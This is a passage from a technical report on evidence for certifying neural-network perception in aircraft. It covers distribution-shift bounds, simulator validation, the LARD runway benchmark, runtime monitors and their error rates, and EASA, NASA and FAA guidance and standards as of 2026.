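$$P_{\text{operation}} \le P_{\text{test}} + \mathrm{TV}(p,q), \qquad \mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\int |p(\mathbf{x}) - q(\mathbf{x})|\,d\mathbf{x}$$

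Here $p$ is the operational distribution and $q$ is the distribution of the tests. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ assign to the same set of conditions. The conditions in which the network fails are one such set, so the bound follows. If snow is the only difference in the example, the distance is 0.01. The bound then adds 0.01 to the failure probability, 20 times the true increase, because it must also hold for a network that fails every time it snows. For a detector with a tested failure probability of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, the bound is at most $10^{-4}$ only if the distance is at most $5 \times 10^{-5}$.

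Such a small distance is very hard to confirm for images. Two sets of photographs normally have no picture in common, so comparing them directly gives the maximum distance of 1 even if both sets come from the same flights. Testers can instead estimate the distance between a few features, such as average brightness, but this gives only a lower limit on the distance between the images, and they need an upper limit. For example, two sets can match in brightness even though only one contains snow.

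### Checking a simulator against real flights

Moss and colleagues, Fremont and colleagues, and the SYSAI team all measured failures on images from the X-Plane flight simulator, so their test images already differed from real conditions. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025) notes that a detector trained only on simulated images usually performs worse in real conditions, and that public runway datasets contain few real images or none. Its tests use a small private set of real images, some taken at night.

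According to *PASS*, researchers commonly measure the visual gap by passing real and simulated images through a fixed, pretrained network and comparing the two sets of features. One such measure uses features from CLIP. These scores can help with choosing between simulators, but a small score doesn't limit how much the failure probability can differ between simulation and reality, for the same reason as with brightness.

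A more direct check compares the network's results on matched pictures. Chen and Negrut (2024), in *Instance Performance Difference*, pair objects in real and synthetic images and measure how similarly a perception algorithm performs on the two. They used it to find the most realistic way of generating images of rocks on lunar terrain. Durand and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for their runway detector. The crew would record the aircraft's position and orientation on each approach, and the simulator would draw the same views. The failure probability in flight then satisfies

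$$P_{\text{real}} \le P_{\text{sim}} + \Pr(\text{success in the simulator, failure in flight})$$

If 100 random approaches show no case of the second kind, the 95% upper bound on the probability of such a case is still 3%. Lowering that bound to $5 \times 10^{-5}$ would take 60,000 approaches without such a case, twice as many as it would take to test the real detector directly against the limit of $10^{-4}$.

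Flight tests are much better at exposing a bad simulator. If the simulator misses failures at 5% of the points a crew might fly, 59 random flights have a 95% chance of revealing at least one. Measuring detection distances takes even fewer flights than counting failures. Suppose the detector first finds the runway at 2.0 nautical miles in the simulator, but at an average of 1.7 miles in ten flights, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is 0.06 miles, so the 0.3-mile gap is clearly not due to chance. The shorter range would nearly double the share of images taken too far away for detection, from 4.6% to 8.9%, under the distribution of distances that Moss and colleagues assumed.

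### One landing scene from five image sources

In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) measured how well runway detectors trained on one kind of artificial image work on another. LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) is a public dataset first released in 2023. The new version has about 110,000 images from three sources that use satellite pictures (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator). A shared file describes each camera position, so all five sources can draw the same scene.

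The runways did not line up across sources at first, because the same coordinates can correspond to slightly different places in each source. An offset of a few metres at a runway corner makes a label unusable, so the team measured the corners separately in each source, with a camera pointing straight down at the runway threshold. Comparing a simulator with real flights requires the same care; otherwise, a misplaced runway in the simulator looks like a network error.

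The researchers trained eleven detectors of the same design: five on a single image source each, five on all but one source, and one on all five sources. They reserved half of the airports for testing. The detector trained on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others. The ArcGIS and Bing detectors worked reasonably well on each other's images but less well on those from Google Earth and Flight Simulator. Google Earth, which combines satellite pictures with three-dimensional buildings, was the best single source. Training on all five gave the best average result.

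Bougacha and colleagues conclude that each image source contributes something. The detector trained on all the sources probably also had several times as many training images as the single-source detectors, which may explain part of its advantage. The X-Plane detector's weakness is harder to explain that way. It scored well on X-Plane images, so anyone who tested it only on those would have been misled. The benchmark has no real footage, night scenes or bad weather, so it doesn't show which source is closest to reality.

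In a separate experiment, the team tested two detectors on runways viewed from slightly outside the approach angles and distances that the operational design domain permits. A detector trained to find only runways inside the domain found 57% of these, while one trained to find both kinds found 95%. The first detector had learned to ignore such runways, so its lower figure doesn't mean that they are harder to see. An assessor has to know whether the designers wanted the detector to report these runways before counting a miss as a failure.

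### Checking the tested limits in flight

A runtime monitor is a program that checks for unfamiliar conditions or implausible outputs during operation and switches to a fallback when it detects either. It can reduce the harm from a shift in conditions that the tests missed, but only if it detects the shift.

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, combines SYSAI with R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive and Unobtrusive Unit), an onboard monitor for the taxiing system. R2U2 checks once or ten times a second whether the aircraft is still within the safe conditions that SYSAI mapped. If a check fails, a switch can replace the network's estimates with those from a simpler method, such as dead reckoning, or the aircraft can stop and contact a remote operator.

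R2U2 uses rules written in temporal logic, which can specify how long a condition may last. One rule raises an alarm if a heading error above 10 degrees persists for more than 10 seconds. Others allow implausible outputs that last less than 2 seconds but limit how many may occur within 20 seconds. The rule for dirt on the lens uses SYSAI's map of the image regions where a dark spot disturbs the network. A conventional algorithm locates the spot, and R2U2 calculates the risk from its position and checks whether it persists, so the system can keep running when the spot is harmless.

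He and Schumann extend this to two networks. The first generally performs better but fails when there is dirt in certain places. The second performs worse overall but is less sensitive to dirt, so the monitor switches to it when a spot appears in one of those places. Another rule prevents the system from switching back and forth too often.

Conventional certification can show only that the monitor applies its rules correctly, so they go too far in writing that the monitor gives an assured result that the active network performs safely. The rules come from X-Plane simulations. One permits taxiing from 9:00 to 14:30, although He and Schumann found that performance drops after 14:00. Time of day is also only a proxy for lighting, since the position of the wing's shadow depends on the season and the runway's direction too. Other rules check the network's own estimates, so the heading rule raises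 no alarm if the aircraft points 15 degrees off the centreline but the network's estimate is zero.

Neither paper reports how often the monitor misses a failure or raises a false alarm.

### Rejecting inconsistent runway points

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) checks the network's answer against the known shape of the runway. The network estimates the position of each runway corner in the image and predicts a standard deviation for each coordinate. Training penalizes it for errors that are large relative to the predicted deviation and for predicting a larger deviation than necessary.

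The check adapts receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), with which satellite receivers detect a faulty signal by comparing it with the others. Four corners give eight coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns. The two extra numbers make a consistency test possible:

1. Find the position and orientation that best fit the predicted corners.
2. Calculate where the corners should appear from there.
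3. Divide each remaining difference by its predicted standard deviation, square the results and add them up.
4. Reject the image if the sum is too large.

If the errors are independent and normally distributed with the predicted standard deviations, the sum exceeds a threshold $t$ with probability $e^{-t/2}$. A threshold of 13.8 then gives one false alarm in 1,000 images. If the true standard deviations are 20% larger than predicted, the rate rises to one in 120. Valentin and colleagues found their network slightly overconfident and suggest increasing its predicted standard deviations by about 20%. They also say that slight underconfidence makes the check more sensitive to faults, but in their formula larger predicted standard deviations make the sum smaller, which would make the check less sensitive.

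The network had made a mistake in which it placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. To test the check, the team applied the same shift to the network's predictions for the validation images. The resulting sums were clearly separate from the normal ones, but the paper gives no rate of missed detections or false alarms. Even if the check caught the shift in all 1,261 validation images, and the images were independent, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for this fault would be 0.24%. The team also split the images at random between training and validation, so the network had probably trained on many of the runways in the validation images. Its predicted deviations may be less reliable at a new airport.

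This check can't detect some errors. If the network picks out a parallel runway of the same size, all four corners still fit together perfectly, but the estimated position is wrong by the distance between the runways. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check gets weaker as the corner errors become more correlated, and fails completely when they move together. Parallel runways are common at large airports, but satellite guidance could reveal the mistake.

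### Missed errors and false alarms

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) report error rates for monitors of a runway detector. They trained the detector on synthetic LARD images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others, counting a detection as correct only if its box matched the runway very closely. The first monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and orientation are within the permitted range. The second compares four properties of the image, including brightness and the amount of edges, with those of the training images. The third compares activations in the network's last layer with those from correct detections.

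The published results imply these rates:

| Monitor | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and orientation | 77% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 80% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Activations | 80% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 52% | 39% | 17.7% |

The first two monitors were barely better than rejecting a fifth of the images at random. Together, the three monitors removed almost half of the errors but also rejected so many correct outputs that the remaining outputs were only slightly more reliable than before. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another, but also say that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

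The researchers then added blur, fog, noise and excess brightness to the test images. With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images and the activation monitor missed 94% of the errors. The image-property monitor missed none, because it rejected every image. In the heaviest fog, it caught 96% of the errors and rejected 94% of the correct outputs. Rejecting so many outputs may be acceptable if fog is outside the operational design domain and the aircraft has other guidance. But with a medium level of frosted blur, the image-property monitor missed 85% of the errors.

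False alarms also add up over an approach. If each image independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a false alarm, an approach with 388 images has a 32% chance of at least one. Requiring several alarms in a row before responding lowers that chance, but the designer then has to measure how alarms cluster, as with missed frames.

### Why the two failure rates don't simply multiply

An aircraft with a monitor fails undetected when the network is wrong and the monitor misses it:

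$$P_{\text{undetected}} = P(\text{network fails}) \times P(\text{monitor misses} \mid \text{network fails})$$

The second factor is the fraction of the network's failures in operation that the monitor misses. Using a miss rate from other tests assumes that the monitor's misses are independent of whatever makes the network fail.

Suppose 99% of approaches are clear and 1% are hazy. In clear air, the network fails once in 1,000 approaches, and the monitor misses 1% of faults. In haze, the network fails on 10% of approaches, and the monitor misses 50% of faults. A tester who inserts artificial faults into randomly chosen approaches measures a miss rate of 1.5%. Multiplying this by the network's overall failure rate of 0.2% gives $3 \times 10^{-5}$, which seems to meet Xwing's limit. The true probability of an undetected failure is $5.1 \times 10^{-4}$, 17 times higher, because half of the network's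 failures happen in haze, where the monitor also misses far more faults. The activation monitor in the noise test also missed a larger share of errors when the network made more of them.

The direct remedy is to measure the monitor's miss rate on real failures, but a good network rarely fails. To show a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the monitor must catch all of 299 independent failures. If the network fails once in 10,000 approaches, collecting that many takes about 3 million approaches. Testing the complete system against a limit of $10^{-4}$ takes only 29,960 approaches and requires no assumption about independence. Measuring the monitor separately is worth the effort mainly when the combined limit is far lower. The tester then has to use simulated failures or importance sampling, and show that the simulated failures resemble the real ones.

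Peper and colleagues instead use new data to check whether an old error table still applies. This check is done before deployment, so it doesn't protect an aircraft if conditions change during a flight.

### What a change of distribution does to a proof

A proof about every input in a set holds however often each input occurs. New conditions change only the probability that an input falls outside the set, so the operator has to estimate that probability again. For the ACAS Xu encounters, this includes finding out how often intruders turn, because the proofs did not cover turning intruders.

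Proofs about images apply to new conditions less often, because they cover such small sets of images. A photograph of a new airport is outside the neighbourhoods of the tested photographs, and it may also be outside what an image generator can produce. The geometric methods carry over better, as long as their assumptions about the camera and the view still hold.

Probabilities calculated from a network's weights no longer hold when conditions change, but for a small network they are easy to update. A tool that has divided the input region into safe and unsafe boxes can keep the boxes and recalculate only their probabilities. The precision of a mined rule and the false-alarm rate of an activation threshold have to be re-estimated from new data, just like a black-box failure rate.

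Results obtained without access to the network's weights can also hold when conditions change. For example, the black-box comparison of the collision-avoidance network with its full table does not depend on how often an aircraft encounters each grid point.

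## What evidence do aviation authorities ask for?

Neither the European aviation authority, EASA, nor its US counterpart has yet adopted a general rule for certifying neural networks. In March 2024, EASA published *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the second issue of a concept paper. The paper sets numbered objectives and describes "anticipated means of compliance", the kinds of evidence EASA expects to accept. EASA says this isn't definitive guidance, but the agency can refer to the paper in a particular project through a Certification Review Item, a document that settles an open question with the applicant.

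The paper covers AI that assists a person (Level 1) or works in a team with one (Level 2). Its examples include Daedalean's visual landing guidance and Boeing's automatic taxiing. EASA left advanced automation (Level 3), which includes aircraft with no human present, to a later issue of the paper. An autonomous aircraft may therefore have to meet other objectives in addition to these.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

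Engineers cannot trace a learned weight to a requirement, so learning assurance controls the data, the training and the tests instead. EASA and Daedalean worked out the process in their first joint project, and Cima and colleagues describe its steps. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which goes down from the aircraft's requirements to the code and back up through tests of progressively larger parts. A neural network needs verification after training and again after conversion for the aircraft's computer, so the V becomes a W.

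For a runway detector, the steps would be:

1. **Requirements.** Engineers derive the detector's requirements from the aircraft's, including its operational design domain.
2. **Data management.** They collect and label images and divide them into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of the network, and a test set.
3. **Learning process management.** They choose the architecture, the training algorithm and the performance measures.
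4. **Training.** They adjust the network until it performs well enough on the validation set.
5. **Learning process verification.** They run the trained network on the test set.
6. **Implementation.** They convert the network for the aircraft's computer.
7. **Inference model verification and integration.** They test the converted network and connect it to the camera and the other systems.
8. **Independent data and learning verification.** They check that the data met the requirements and that the earlier checks were complete.
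9. **Requirements verification.** They test the whole system against its original requirements.

EASA warns that if the network does badly on the test set and the engineers go back to improve it, they may need a new, independent test set. For a camera system, that could mean another flight campaign. For now, EASA also won't accept networks that keep learning in service, which would exclude NASA's 2010 adaptive flight controller.

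Changes after approval require engineers to repeat some of the work. If an operator wants to use an approved network at a new airport, the objectives on generalisation, stability and robustness apply again. If the same network is moved to a different computer, the evidence about its training remains valid, but engineers have to verify the converted network again.

### What EASA names as evidence

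| Objectives | Black-box tests | Internal analysis | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and representative data (DM-07, DM-08) | Statistics of the data, without running the network | None named | None named |
| Generalisation (LM-04, LM-14) | Bounds from a large held-out test | Bounds from the network's complexity, "often too large" | The mathematics behind both kinds of bound |
| Stability (LM-12, IMP-09) | Test cases with realistic disturbances | None named | None named |
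| Robustness (LM-13, IMP-10) | Bad weather, inputs outside the domain, adversarial inputs | Solvers that search for adversarial inputs | "Promising", but "limited to local evaluations" |
| Unchanged properties after conversion (IMP-06) | The same test set before and after | Analysis of the implementation | "Expected to be necessary" |
| Explainability (EXP-02, EXP-03) | Simple models fitted around one input | Pictures of filters and activations | None named |
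| Monitoring (EXP-04 to EXP-08) | Checks of inputs, outputs and confidence | Permitted, but no method named | None named |

### Data and generalisation

EASA calls a data set representative if its examples are independent draws from the intended distribution. For simple quantities such as altitude or image brightness, it suggests standard statistical tests for comparing distributions. It acknowledges that these tests may not be enough for images, because nobody can list every background. One alternative is a discriminator, a function that takes a whole data set and returns the probability that it comes from the intended distribution. Testers can check the discriminator with unlabelled images, but only against the kinds of unsuitable data they think of.

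One suggested method divides the operational design domain into boxes and counts the examples in each. Six parameters with three intervals each give 729 boxes. Xwing's certification set of 3,488 images is large enough to put at least four in every box, but the images come from only nine flights. If the weather and time of day stay the same during a flight, nine flights can cover all nine combinations of these two parameters only if each flight has a different combination.

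EASA also wants the performance evaluation to cover all pairs of parameters. Six parameters with ten values each have 1,500 pairs of values, and 121 well-chosen tests can include them all. But those tests include at most 121 of the 1,000 combinations of values for any three parameters. A detector that fails only on steep approaches in heavy rain at dusk would probably pass all 121 tests.

The test set of a safety-related system must share no data points with the training or validation sets. Read literally, this rule would allow one frame of a landing to be in the training set and the next frame in the test set. Xwing's stricter rule keeps each landing sequence in a single set, which fits better with EASA's own requirement that data points be drawn independently.

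EASA asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds" but acknowledges that bounds based on complexity usually require an unreasonable amount of training data. In the meantime, it points to bounds from a held-out test, so in practice the evidence for this objective comes from a black-box test. The objective sets no minimum number of tests. The applicant measures performance and passes the result to the safety assessment, where the limit on the failure probability applies.

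EASA would ideally like the test set to consist of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at the limits of the flight envelope. For Xwing's detector, this suggests a test of 29,960 real approaches without a miss. The estimate from 999 simulated images could supplement such a test but hardly replace it.

Two further objectives require applicants who use a surrogate model to establish how accurate the reference simulation is, and to identify and mitigate the extra uncertainty that the surrogate introduces. EASA means models that replace computationally intensive physical simulations, but the same reasoning applies to a failure probability calculated from a Gaussian process. Moss and colleagues' estimate for the runway detector has no confidence interval, so it would need more work to meet such a requirement.

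### Stability and robustness

EASA uses "stability" for small disturbances such as sensor noise, and "robustness" for adverse conditions such as snow or fog. The stability tests must cover the whole operational design domain, with disturbances as large as those expected there. Some proofs are therefore not useful evidence, including those Venus produced for the obstacle images, which covered only changes too small for an ordinary camera to record.

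A separate objective (LM-11) concerns the stability of training. Developers examine how much the result changes when they replace some training examples, introduce labelling errors or start from different random weights. A tester who receives only the finished network can't run these tests, even with full access to its weights, because they require retraining the network.

EASA sees a use for proof tools in checking robustness, and one of its suggestions is a form of falsification. A solver of the kind Venus uses searches for an input that makes the network fail, and the developers add that input to the training data. Fremont and colleagues' results suggest caution about this retraining, since one of their taxiing networks got worse after further training with added scenes of the runway crossing.

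EASA's strongest wording on formal methods concerns the step where the network is converted to run on the aircraft's computer. EASA expects that specific verification methods, such as formal ones, will be needed to show that the conversion preserves the network's properties. But the introduction to the same step also mentions a possible check that the results on the same test set are unchanged, so it is unclear whether EASA would insist on a proof. Repeating the test catches large changes well, but if the conversion alters the answer for one image in a million, a test with 30,000 independent images has only a 3% chance of including such an image.

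### Explanations and monitoring

EASA wants explanations to clarify how a network's outputs depend on its inputs and to help find bias or unintended behaviour. The methods it mentions include pictures of what a network's filters respond to and maps of the pixels that most influenced an output. Most of these methods need the network's weights or activations, but local approximation can work without them. The tester varies an image slightly, records the outputs and fits a simple model to them.

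Xwing's decision not to examine the network's internals would therefore leave it with few ways to meet these objectives. It may still have some, because EASA calls its list illustrative and expects better methods to emerge from research. Until there is an agreed way to judge whether an explanation is correct, it is hard to tell how much confidence an explanation should give an assessor.

The monitoring objectives require the system to indicate its confidence in its outputs, to check that inputs and outputs stay within specified limits, and to record the results. EASA doesn't prescribe the method, so a check on the shape of the runway and an alarm based on the network's activations could both qualify.

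The system must also monitor the distribution of its inputs. This is harder than checking each input, because one approach isn't enough to tell whether steep approaches have become more common. If the standard deviation of the glide slope rises from 0.5 to 0.6 degrees, the operator needs about 100 approaches for an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A detector that fails only above 5 degrees would be 13 times as likely to fail on each of those approaches. EASA wants applicants to look for such drift in data recorded during daily operation, which can limit how long the drift goes unnoticed but can't protect the first flights after it begins.

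### What the MLEAP project found

EASA started the MLEAP project to find concrete ways of meeting the objectives on data, generalisation and robustness, and hoped the results would streamline approval. The results leave a lot to expert judgement, at least on data.

In the executive summary of the *MLEAP* final report, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues identify more than 15 factors that affect whether data are complete and representative. No method they tested could isolate the effect of even some of these factors. For tables and images, the methods gave helpful but vague information that experts had to interpret. The speech experiments produced nothing helpful. They recommend using the operational design domain to specify the data in advance, then using the trained network's behaviour to find what data are missing. The second step resembles what Fremont and colleagues did when they found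 the runway crossing and generated more images of it.

On generalisation, Galibert and colleagues warn of avoidable mistakes that can harm a system's performance, such as misunderstanding the generalisation bounds, splitting the data badly or choosing an unsuitable measure of success. An assessor can check the development records for these mistakes without new theory.

In its work on robustness, the MLEAP consortium classifies image disturbances by what they change, from single pixels to objects, scenes and whole scenarios. Sensor noise changes pixels, while a vehicle on the runway changes the scene, so a proof about small pixel changes doesn't cover the vehicle. Its findings are the consortium's opinion and don't commit EASA. The agency also planned to use the results of a project with Collins Aerospace. That project's April 2023 report identified formal methods as an efficient way to meet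 certification objectives.

### What NASA recommends

NASA wrote its 2024 memorandum to help the FAA and the industry's standards committees develop their own guidance. It covers networks that learn from labelled examples and don't change after training. Agogino and colleagues ask for evidence that such a network meets the intent of its validated requirements and doesn't cause or contribute to a failure of the aircraft. The evidence should cover every stage of development, including the choice of algorithm. Developers should measure performance during training, on the finished network and again on the version that will fly.

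Agogino and colleagues say that generalisation "can only be empirically determined", because nobody can sample every possible input. Like EASA, they make test data central for this reason, and want those data to be independent of the training data but drawn from the same distribution. They recommend a broader role for formal methods than EASA does, which includes stating requirements precisely as well as checking whether the network meets them.

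They found several subtly different definitions of robustness in existing guidance, so an applicant could satisfy one document and fail another with the same results. Their definition requires a network to keep its intended behaviour when the input varies within set limits, even if the inputs no longer follow the training distribution. They make an exception for the boundaries between classes, where the output should change. Collision avoidance needs this exception because at some point a small change in the intruder's position has to change the advisory from a left turn to a right turn.

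The memorandum doesn't specify how much evidence is enough for a given level of criticality, and it notes that common performance measures are hard to relate to safety objectives. The closed-loop models of the taxiing system are meant to relate the two, but an assessor would still have to decide whether to trust the models' assumptions.

### Rules and standards in October 2026

EASA is turning its guidance into rules under task RMT.0742. It describes the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers only systems that assist people or cooperate with them. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026), the proposal came out in November 2025, the comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to the comments.

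Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* says EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. AVweb reports that a new edition of the concept paper, released in June 2026, extends the agency's work to Level 3 and reinforcement learning. Neither the concept paper nor the proposal is binding. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* dates this phase of the agency's work from 2024 to 2027.

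SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint industry standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. It was still a draft when its status was last confirmed. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft until mid-September 2025. That August, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists 31 December 2026. Publication alone wouldn't make the standard binding, and applicants could rely on it as an accepted route to approval only once the authorities recognised it, as they have with DO-178C.

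The US FAA published Version I of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The roadmap sets out principles and priorities but isn't binding. Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance* reports the FAA's view that the industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI. Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, notes that the FAA's roadmap gives no timetable, whereas EASA's projects fully autonomous airliners around 2050.

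The FAA also planned to tell applicants, in a policy statement due in late 2024, to disclose any use of AI early and discuss a route to certification, according to Urban Air Mobility News. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

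### Certification projects

An authority can approve a system before general rules exist by setting special conditions for that project. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA was working on several AI projects. Guillaume Soudain, who manages the agency's AI programme, said EASA might certify an AI-based traffic detection system early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once the system was in service. It is unclear whether this happened. The article doesn't name the manufacturer or give the development assurance level.

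Daedalean was developing a system of this kind, which uses a neural network to find other aircraft in camera images. Cima and colleagues say the company had partnered with Honeywell and Avidyne to bring the first machine-learning avionics to market. These facts don't establish that EASA's project was Daedalean's.

Xwing said in 2023 that its method for estimating failure probability was supplementing an FAA certification, but this doesn't show that the FAA accepted the estimate as evidence. The outcome of both companies' applications remains unclear.

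Approving a traffic detector would set only a limited precedent for autonomous flight if a pilot remains responsible for avoiding the other aircraft. In July 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* still described safety-critical roles as a step manufacturers had yet to take. The first applicant with a network that steers a commercial aircraft will therefore probably have to agree with the authority on what counts as enough evidence, without an earlier case to follow.
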